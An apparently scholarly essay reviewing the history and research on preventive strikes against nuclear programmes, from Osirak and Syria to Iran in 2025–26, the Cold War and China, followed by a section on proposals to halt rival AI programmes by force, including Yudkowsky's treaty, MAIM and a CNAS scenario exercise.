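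In 2007 Robert Gates and Condoleezza Rice feared that a strike on Syria's reactor would start a regional war, but Assad did not retaliate. The Israeli officers who expected him to stay silent if Israel did were right. In 2014 the Islamic State seized the stretch of the Euphrates where the reactor had stood. Because of the raid, there was no reactor for it to capture, a benefit that none of the raid's advocates is known to have predicted.

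In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why Syria differed from Iraq. A state at an early stage may decide that starting again would take too much, especially if it needs a foreign supplier, as Syria had needed North Korea for its reactor. A state that has trained its own experts and built its own plants has more to recover and more people with an interest in recovering it. But Syria offers only a short test of her idea, because the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very hard whatever Assad wanted.

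### Iran since June 2025

In the same 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer put Iran at the dangerous end of the scale. Iran could already make bomb material, but its leaders did not seem to have agreed to build a bomb, and she warned that an attack might lead them to agree. Fifteen years later, there is still no public evidence that this has happened, though there is also much less evidence of any kind.

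Officials gave very different estimates of what the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 had achieved. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). CIA director John Ratcliffe told Congress that Iran would need years to overcome the damage, especially the loss of its only known plant for turning uranium into metal (Al-Monitor, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several other estimates.

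| Source of the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Programme set back a few months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Ability to build weapons set back "many years" |
| Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard | June 2025 | "Years" to rebuild the main sites |
| IAEA director Rafael Grossi | 29 June 2025 | Enrichment could resume in "a matter of months" |
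| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | Programme set back one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025, reported in May 2026 | Nine months to a year needed for a bomb, up from three to six months |

Several of these can be true together. Iran might need years to replace three large enrichment plants but only months to set up a small hidden one, which would be enough if it still had its most enriched uranium. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* takes Israel's view seriously because Israel had penetrated Iran's institutions thoroughly. It says a fast recovery can't be ruled out, though a lot would have to go right for Iran.

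The last row is the most useful for judging the strikes because it gives the time to a weapon both before and after them, a difference of about six months. Middle East Eye (2026) carried the figures from a Reuters report, along with the finding that more than two months of war in 2026 had not changed them. Strikes in 2026 did hit nuclear sites, including the entrances to an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Khondab, but they evidently deprived Iran of nothing more that it would need for a bomb. The unchanged estimate also suggests that American agencies had not seen Iran rebuild.

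Such an estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. Adding six months to that time is useful only if someone notices the decision, and the strikes made it harder to notice.

#### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has not been able to check since. Iran had been storing some of this uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite pictures from February 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how the agency lost track of the rest of the programme.

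The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That month Grossi attended two rounds of talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva, the second of them two days before the new war began.

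The strikes caused only part of the agency's ignorance. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had. But until the bombing, inspectors could still verify the uranium, and they had measured all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms.

Inspectors' clearest loss of knowledge concerns a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, located somewhere at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when Israel's attack began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains any uranium or is just an empty hall.

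The memorandum of June 2026 did not settle whether Iran would admit inspectors. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to do so, and two days later Grossi said the memorandum gave his inspectors access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over old traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

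In Bas and Coe's model, a state watching a rival's nuclear programme grows more suspicious with every year without news. Iran's enemies are now in that position. They could attack again even if Iran is not working on a bomb, and they would not know where to aim.

### The Soviet Union with the bomb

Advocates of striking the Soviet Union forecast both its weapons and its conduct. After the first Soviet test exposed their earlier errors, they and their opponents forecast its weapons fairly accurately. NSC 68 predicted about 200 Soviet bombs by 1954, and the later estimate for that year is 150. The forecasts of conduct were more extreme. Russell saw no alternative to war except submission, and von Neumann thought total war was probable.

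Neither happened, but the bomb did make Stalin bolder in at least one case. When Kim Il Sung came to Moscow in the spring of 1950 for permission to invade South Korea, Stalin told him that the United States was less likely to intervene now that the Soviet Union had the bomb, according to a Soviet summary of their talks. The United States did intervene, and the war killed millions. Stalin also cited the Communist victory in China and his new alliance with Mao, so he might have approved the invasion without a bomb. Once the Americans were fighting, he was careful to send no ground troops and to disguise his pilots.

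The Berlin crises are weaker evidence for the advocates. Stalin blockaded the city in June 1948 and gave up in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet nuclear test. In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, who had a nuclear arsenal, gave the Western powers six months to leave. He let that deadline pass, made a new threat in 1961 and then settled for sealing off East Berlin with a wall. Nuclear weapons made the second crisis far more dangerous, but he did not get West Berlin.

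In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which he could not have done if an earlier strike had kept the Soviet Union disarmed. He withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union sent its army into Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but it never attacked a NATO country.

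### China and North Korea

Kennedy had called a nuclear China "intolerable". On the day of its first test, 16 October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Nobody can verify such a promise, but for decades China's arsenal was consistent with it. China had few missiles, stored most of its warheads separately, and relied on its ability to retaliate. In 1964 Pentagon officials had warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could kill 100 million people. China deployed its first missile that could reach the whole United States in 1981, and had only about twenty of them in the 1990s.

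China fought American troops on the ground in Korea before it had a nuclear bomb and has not done so since, though its anti-aircraft units in North Vietnam fought American aircraft between 1965 and 1969. It ambushed Soviet soldiers in 1969 and invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in 1979. It did not threaten to use nuclear weapons in either attack, but having them may have made Mao feel safer in ordering the 1969 ambush.

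Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious China therefore held up well for about half a century. It now needs qualifying, because China has expanded its arsenal from a few hundred warheads to about 600 by 2025 and is still building. His critics were right about two other things. The first was the spread of nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan followed with its own programme, for which China reportedly supplied a bomb design. The second was George Rathjens's argument that a small force might deter an American president. In the mid-1990s a Chinese general reportedly remarked that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taiwan.

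In 2006 William Perry and Ashton Carter wanted to threaten North Korea with a strike on a Taepodong missile on its launch pad. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October and an intercontinental missile in 2017. Destroying the Taepodong would not have affected the country's plutonium. It might have slowed the missile work, but that took more than a decade even without a strike.

Stalin's remark to Kim and China's reported help to Pakistan were both consequences of the spread of nuclear weapons, and the remark may have contributed to the Korean War. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Fuhrmann quotes, therefore goes too far when he calls the consequences of the spread "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible".

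### Luck and near-misses

Advocates of a strike can reasonably reply that a country can take a terrible risk for forty years and escape disaster. If the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the Soviet collapse was still 66 per cent. The peaceful outcome is therefore only weak evidence against an estimate of 1 per cent, though it is stronger evidence against higher estimates. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war was only 12 per cent, so someone who thought the two estimates equally likely in 1949 should have favoured the lower one by about 85 to 15 by 1991.

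A count of wars leaves out the evidence from near-misses. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba. According to one officer's later account, the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

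The advocates' calculation can still favour a strike, but only if an early war would have removed the danger for good. If a late Cold War exchange would have killed 300 million people, a 34 per cent chance of one is worse, on average, than a certain war in 1948 that killed 20 million. But with 50 bombs and no means of occupying the Soviet Union quickly, the United States would more likely have faced a long war in Europe, followed by a government in Moscow with every reason to build bombs in secret, as Saddam tried to do after losing one reactor.

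The Cuban case also counts against strikes. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb the missile sites before they were operational and then invade. They did not know that the Soviet force on the island had roughly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which it could have used against an invasion. Kennedy rejected the Chiefs' advice, which was part of the luck that kept the crisis from becoming a nuclear war.

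### Comparing the two groups

Iraq and Syria, which were struck, never got a bomb, and Iran, also struck, is not known to have one, while the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, which were spared, all built one. This record supports the advocates of strikes less than it seems to, because governments did not choose their targets at random. They attacked programmes that looked weak enough and held back where they expected a large war or had too few bombs of their own. The Soviet Union and China also had more scientists and industry than Iraq or Syria, and would probably have built a bomb eventually even if they had been struck. Statistical studies can adjust for some of these differences, but there have been very few strikes to study.

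Historians cannot say how many years the Osirak raid set Iraq back, or whether sparing the Soviet Union was wise or just lucky, because they cannot see the same country with and without a strike. They can still reject the most confident claims. Neither war with a nuclear Soviet Union nor Western submission to it was certain, because neither happened. In 1991 inspectors found a much larger Iraqi nuclear effort, so the Osirak raid had not ended it.

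The evidence that strikes reduced what outsiders knew about the programmes is nearly as strong, since documents record who blocked outside scrutiny and when. Iraq stayed in the treaty to deceive its inspectors, Syria cleared the ruins before inspectors came, and Iran ended its cooperation in the weeks after the bombing. All three had hidden things before they were bombed. But a government that bombs a programme it can partly see should expect to see less of it afterwards, and to rely on older information if it has to strike again.

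## Statistics and experiments on advisers and the choice to strike

After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to list every attack on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with attacks that governments had seriously considered but not carried out. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) analyses both lists up to 2000. It counts a strike as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised it, asked another country to help with it, or argued for it in private.

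Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several cases that are much less famous than the American debate over China:

| When | Government | Target | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's main nuclear site, Dimona | Planned to destroy it, possibly with Soviet help |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | Asked the United States for help and got none |
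| 1977 | Israel | Iraq's nuclear sites | Proposed joint strikes to Iran, which was not interested |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Sought a joint operation with Israel; Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute |
| 1984 | Pakistan | Nuclear sites in India | Officials considered an attack |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear sites | William Perry, then defence secretary, was "prepared to risk a war"; a deal ended the crisis |

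### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to strike another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when the two had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly authoritarian, and when their foreign policies conflicted. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic one, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, built a bomb or considered it. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow even to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not strike Algeria's programme.

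In the statistical model, the coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very unlikely to be zero but could be anywhere from modest to very large. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, another team reran the original data and code for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* in 2020 and got the same figures. The rerun confirms the calculations but not the list of cases, and with so few attacks, coding a handful of them differently could change the estimate a great deal.

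In the 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. But some leaders did cite these fears. Indian officials spared Kahuta partly because they feared that "the international community would condemn us", and George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that bombing Syria's reactor without warning "would create severe blowback".

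The testimony is more convincing than the statistics on this point. With so few attacks, researchers could easily miss a real deterrent effect. Their coding makes this more likely, because it includes India among the states that targeted Pakistan's programme, even though fear of condemnation helped to stop India from attacking. Fuhrmann still lists the drawbacks of attacking among the likely influences on leaders, though he acknowledges that many of these influences were statistically insignificant.

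### Whether the attacks gained time

In 2011 Kreps and Fuhrmann published a second study, which examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the nuclear programmes they targeted. Wartime attacks did poorly, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and set back production by only a few months. Peacetime attacks did better, but the delays were modest.

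Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Neither raid's effect is clear enough to estimate how long such strikes typically delay a nuclear program.

The attacks that gained time came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's legal case is weakest. But Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear weapons programmes with outbreaks of armed conflict across many countries and found that the risk of conflict grew as a state got closer to a weapon. Bas and Coe's historical data show a similar pattern. If both findings hold, states tend to attack when a strike is less likely to gain much time.

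In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had ever fought a war with Iran. They also expected an attack to work poorly, because Iran's nuclear sites were scattered and some were probably secret. The second forecast has held up well, since inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium and still cannot locate one of its enrichment plants.

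The first forecast is harder to judge. Israel and Iran fired directly at each other in 2024, so they had a history of violence by the time Israel attacked in 2025. The attack is therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory is less useful for forecasting because such a history can develop within months. The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 would double the number of peacetime strikes, if they count as peacetime strikes.

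### Leaders facing the same programme

In *All Options on the Table*, political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues that when a rival is close to getting a nuclear bomb, only leaders who believe the spread of nuclear weapons is destabilising will consider preventive force. She looks for evidence of this belief from before the leaders took office, which reduces the risk of inferring it from the decision she wants to explain.

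Whitlark's comparison of Kennedy and Johnson is useful because China's nuclear programme and most of the senior advisers stayed the same when the president changed. As Volpe (2018) summarises her argument in *Article Review 91*, Kennedy had long worried about nuclear accidents and about each new nuclear state inspiring others, and he doubted that he could deter Mao, so he looked into military options. Johnson came to office with less developed views on foreign affairs. Whitlark calls him a "weak optimist" who trusted deterrence and did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack.

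The argument works well for Kennedy, who was alarmed before his government had analysed what a Chinese bomb would change.

Whitlark's argument works less well for Johnson. Volpe points out that Kennedy had already ordered studies of how to stop China, so Johnson did not need to ask for any. He may have read them and decided it was too late. After China's nuclear test, he appointed a panel that considered using force. Whitlark doesn't count this as consideration, because the panel's members were outside the government. A stronger objection is that in September 1964 Johnson approved approaching the Soviets about possible joint military action. Asking another country to help with a strike is serious consideration by Fuhrmann and Kreps's definition.

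Whitlark uses a narrower definition, under which leaders have considered force only if they set part of the national security apparatus to work and request feasibility studies. She codes George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria, although he heard Cheney argue for it and wrote that the Air Force could destroy the reactor, "no sweat". Under Fuhrmann and Kreps's rules, Cheney's private advocacy alone would count as considering force. A theory about which leaders consider force depends heavily on the definition used.

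Volpe also objects that optimists are too rare to explain why so few presidents have attacked. Since the Cold War, almost every senior American security official has regarded the spread of nuclear weapons as deeply dangerous. Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz were strong pessimists under the first President Bush, but the administration would not even discuss force against North Korea, for fear of spoiling its diplomacy.

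*Trump's Nuclear Views* (2025) similarly offers Trump's beliefs about nuclear weapons as an explanation for the American strikes on Iran. Those beliefs may explain why he was willing to bomb at all, but they are unlikely to explain why he restrained Israel in April 2025 and joined its attack in June, because they probably did not change in those two months.

### What hawkish advisers change

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether advisers influence decisions or leaders' own beliefs decide everything. They used records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with more than 100,000 remarks by 1,134 people.

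The researchers estimated how hawkish each person was without using what that person said in the meetings. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the American foreign policy elite answered 15 questions about military force. They trained a model to predict those answers from facts such as party, education, decade of birth, and military or diplomatic experience, then applied it to the people in the meetings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Admiral Arthur Radford scored 0.72 and President Eisenhower 0.38 for 1954. The scores fit their conduct that year, when Radford backed Project Control's plan for coercing the Soviet Union and Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war.

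In a sample of 258 meetings, presidents asked for information or advice in about a third of their remarks, and there was some disagreement in 64 per cent of the meetings. So most of these meetings were not held just to announce a decision. In another sample, of 425 meetings, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict.

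The full set of meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Conflictual decisions were more likely when hawks dominated the discussion, even among meetings under the same president. This is good evidence that advisers influence decisions, but it can't fully rule out that presidents already leaning towards force invite more generals.

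For preventive strikes in particular, the study has some important gaps:

- It excludes meetings without the president, such as the lunch in September 1964 at which four advisers agreed not to attack China alone.
- It does not count a request for further study as a decision, so a president who postpones a strike by asking for another paper may leave no trace in the results.
- It estimates hawkishness from a person's background. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally score higher than secretaries of state, but General Matthew Ridgway opposed preventive war in 1954 and General Curtis LeMay called force against China unrealistic in 1963.

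Generals may be more willing than diplomats to recommend threats or higher military spending, but also quicker to see how a preventive strike could fail. The research is continuing and now draws on nearly 700,000 pages of records, according to MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Joshua Kertzer.

### Why some advisers carry more weight

Advisers can also influence a leader by threatening to leak or to criticise a decision in public. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that this gives hawkish advisers an advantage over dovish presidents. Voters tend to doubt that doves are tough enough, so a dovish president who overrules hawkish advisers risks confirming that doubt, and may make concessions to keep them quiet. A hawkish president can often win over a reluctant dovish adviser with a smaller concession, such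 as a change in procedure. George W. Bush's decision to go to the United Nations, as Colin Powell wanted, before invading Iraq fits this pattern.

The early Cold War fits less well, because the advocates of war whom Truman's government disciplined in 1950 had too little public standing to do him much political harm.

Military experience can also give opponents of a strike more weight. Jost and Kertzer, in *Armies and Influence*, find that the public defers more to people with military backgrounds, even on non-military questions. That may be one reason the retired Israeli security chiefs who criticized Benjamin Netanyahu were so hard to dismiss. Saunders's theory also implies that people learn more from a hawk who opposes a war than from a dove who does. But Jost and colleagues found that advisers did not, on average, argue against type.

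*No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares the two Bush presidencies' wars with Iraq. Many of the same advisers served both the very experienced father and his much less experienced son. Saunders argues that experienced advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced leader, because such a leader is less able to check their work. Her argument is plausible, but the 2001 attacks also changed what the younger Bush and his advisers feared, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of experience.

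Leaders also control who gets to speak. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders depend on advisers for information but design the process to limit the advisers' influence. Johnson excluded his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, from meetings on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. A year earlier, when the CIA's Richard Helms was raising the possibility of a strike on Chinese nuclear plants, White House staff told him to keep quiet about them.

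In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost explains why leaders accept worse information than they could have. Agencies that compete and can check one another's reports give better advice, but they also have more power to punish a leader politically. Leaders who fear this may prefer a weaker system and miscalculate because of it. Better information does not always change a decision, however. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the Energy Department's dissent reached the president but did not change the policy.

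A conditional threat can also fail when poor communication leaves the other side unsure whether it has been threatened. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) use sources from six countries to examine how a government's own institutions can garble its messages to a rival, as India's did before its wars with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. In 1969, American officials disagreed about whether a Soviet diplomat's questions about bombing China were a signal from Moscow.

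### Hawkish biases in groups

Psychologists have identified several habits of judgment that make people more inclined to fight. In reactive devaluation, people think less of an offer because an enemy made it. The intentionality bias leads them to see harm as deliberate. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told participants about a company chairman who cared only about profit and approved a project with a side effect on the environment. When the project harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally when the effect was good.

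A third habit is taking risks to avoid a certain loss. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92 per cent chose it. A leader who sees a rival's bomb as a certain loss may favour a strike for the same reason, even if striking makes the expected outcome worse.

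Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* describes a wargame in which the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Players ranked themselves against the others before the game, and on average they expected to do better than they did.

In three large experiments reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) found that groups that discussed a decision were as prone to these errors as individuals. The experiments tested reactive devaluation, the intentionality bias and risk-taking to avoid losses. Neither putting one member in charge nor letting members decide as equals significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

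Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), that the results challenge the idea of groups as a "panacea". The results fit the Israeli cabinet's long debates over Osirak, which still ended in a raid. In 2007, by contrast, discussion left Cheney isolated in favoring a strike, but Bush's other advisers had specific objections to it. The experiments tested whether discussion itself reduces bias, so they do not rule out that an expert with new information can change the decision. Jost and colleagues' results suggest that who takes part matters more than whether a meeting is held.

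### Public support for a strike

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks ran an experiment on preventive strikes for *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They described a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked roughly 760 British and 1,270 American adults whether they would support bombing its nuclear sites. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy.

| Share supporting a strike | Against a non-democracy | Against a democracy |
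|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34% | 21% |
| United States | 53% | 42% |

People found democracies less threatening and had more moral objections to attacking them, which supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about authoritarian targets. In the historical record, authoritarian targets also differed from democracies in many other ways, but in the experiment only the features that the researchers varied could systematically affect the answers. Even so, two in five Americans were willing to bomb a democracy. Respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and support might fall once people heard a general describe the likely retaliation.

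### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

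Experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many sources and changed their minds readily. John von Neumann's certainty about war with the Soviet Union fits the first style, and Robert Johnson's long list of ways an attack on China could go wrong is closer to the second. But two famous cases prove little, and Johnson's estimate of when China could enrich uranium was years too late.

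Tetlock's figures are especially discouraging for preventive strikes, because the case for one needs several forecasts to be right at once. Suppose an adviser is certain that the rival will get the bomb, that deterrence will fail, that the bombers will find the important sites and that the rival will not quickly rebuild. If each of these forecasts has a three in four chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 32 per cent of the time. The case against a strike also depends on forecasts, such as the regional war that Bush's advisers feared in 2007, so weak forecasting does not automatically favour waiting.

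Tetlock later found that people can get better at forecasting. In a tournament that American intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015, his team's volunteers estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions and learned how accurate they had been. Those who worked in teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than those who worked alone. The teams had training, repeated practice and regular scores, which advisers on preventive strikes rarely get. This may explain why teamwork helped in the tournament, despite the finding that groups don't reduce hawkish biases. Most of the tournament's questions also had answers within a year, while an adviser may wait a decade to learn whether a rival would have built the bomb, and may never find out if a strike takes place.

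## Proposals to stop a rival's AI programme by force

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the United States could have turned its atomic monopoly into lasting control of the world. He wrote that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann had favoured launching or threatening a first strike, and that it may be a sign of progress that the idea now sounds silly or obscene. Bostrom was interested in what a state might do if it were the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. More recent writers have asked what other states should do to stop such a state. They disagree about whom to attack and under what conditions, and some do not recommend an attack.

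### A treaty enforced by airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control. In a *Time* article in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would agree to cap the computing power used for training and to track specialised AI chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons.

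Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, kept this condition in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The signatories would first tell the offending government how much its data centre frightened them, and would attack only if diplomacy failed. The book suggests a very low threshold of eight of the best AI chips of 2024, above which ownership would require international monitoring.

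This is a conditional threat, like Russell's demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. It is fairer than most such threats because the United States would have to stop its own programmes too.

The case for it depends on the belief that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that building one with present methods would kill everyone. If that is right, it does not matter which country builds it, and even a terrible war would be better. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, share this belief. They are researchers at MIRI, and they want governments to build the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI everywhere, which they call an "off switch". They think a halt might have to last decades. They rated four possible futures for the risks each would carry:

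| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project races ahead | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The low rating for war in the first row assumes that the great powers agree. If they had to enforce the halt against a nuclear-armed country that refused to join, the risk of war would be closer to that in the last row.

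Yudkowsky is about as sure of disaster as von Neumann was of war with the Soviet Union, but a less certain person could still accept much of his argument. Even a one-in-ten chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any past war has caused. It is harder to judge whether bombing one data centre would remove the danger or just delay it by a few months. The proposal depends mainly on the treaty, because a strike is useful only if nearly everyone else has already stopped.

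### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a voluntary ban could work, because armies want the capabilities it would prohibit and nobody could verify that they had given them up. They are just as sceptical of a crash American programme to build superintelligence first, because they expect China to sabotage it.

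Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. The rivals could start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary", and suggest that states avoid the need for such attacks by getting better at cyberattacks.

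They therefore do not advocate bombing, but they do more than predict, because they recommend that states prepare sabotage and leave their own largest AI projects exposed to it. They also want data centres far from cities, a shared understanding of how each side would escalate, and inspections. In their short history of preventive thinking, they write that Russell "proposed preventive nuclear strikes" but leave out his condition. MAIM is also a conditional threat, so the omission makes their precedent look more extreme than their proposal.

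The best argument for MAIM is an analogy with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable because a side that felt safe might be tempted to attack. Similarly, a government might tolerate a rival's AI progress if it could see that progress and stop it if necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone recommends, and that agreed rules would be better than panic. They hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to something easier to verify.

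In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely such a standoff is. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and that China would be the one to sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would act and delay the American effort by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent, though the figures are one person's judgment.

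### Stokes's scenario exercise

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, came closer to military planning. He wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The paper assumes for the sake of analysis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here. One of its nine recommendations is that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might keep China from reaching AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China and to prepare to steal its AGI if China gets there first.

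Some press coverage made this sound more aggressive. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which Stokes describes how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. The passage describes sabotage but does not recommend it, and officials who run the exercise might well conclude that a strike would fail.

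Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September. The Chinese news site Guancha relayed a *South China Morning Post* account of it in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). According to Guancha, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Guancha also says his report lists military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options, including a preventive strike before China has AGI. So Stokes wants the government to be able to strike, but neither the recommendation nor the reported remarks advise it to do so.

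Stokes's best argument is that a president who first meets this question in a crisis will have to improvise. He compared the task to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of attacking China's nuclear plants supports him, because officials who examined the idea in advance found that an attack would gain them little. Stokes's analysis also contains reasons for restraint. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that it is not the overriding goal for AI developers in China that it is in Silicon Valley.

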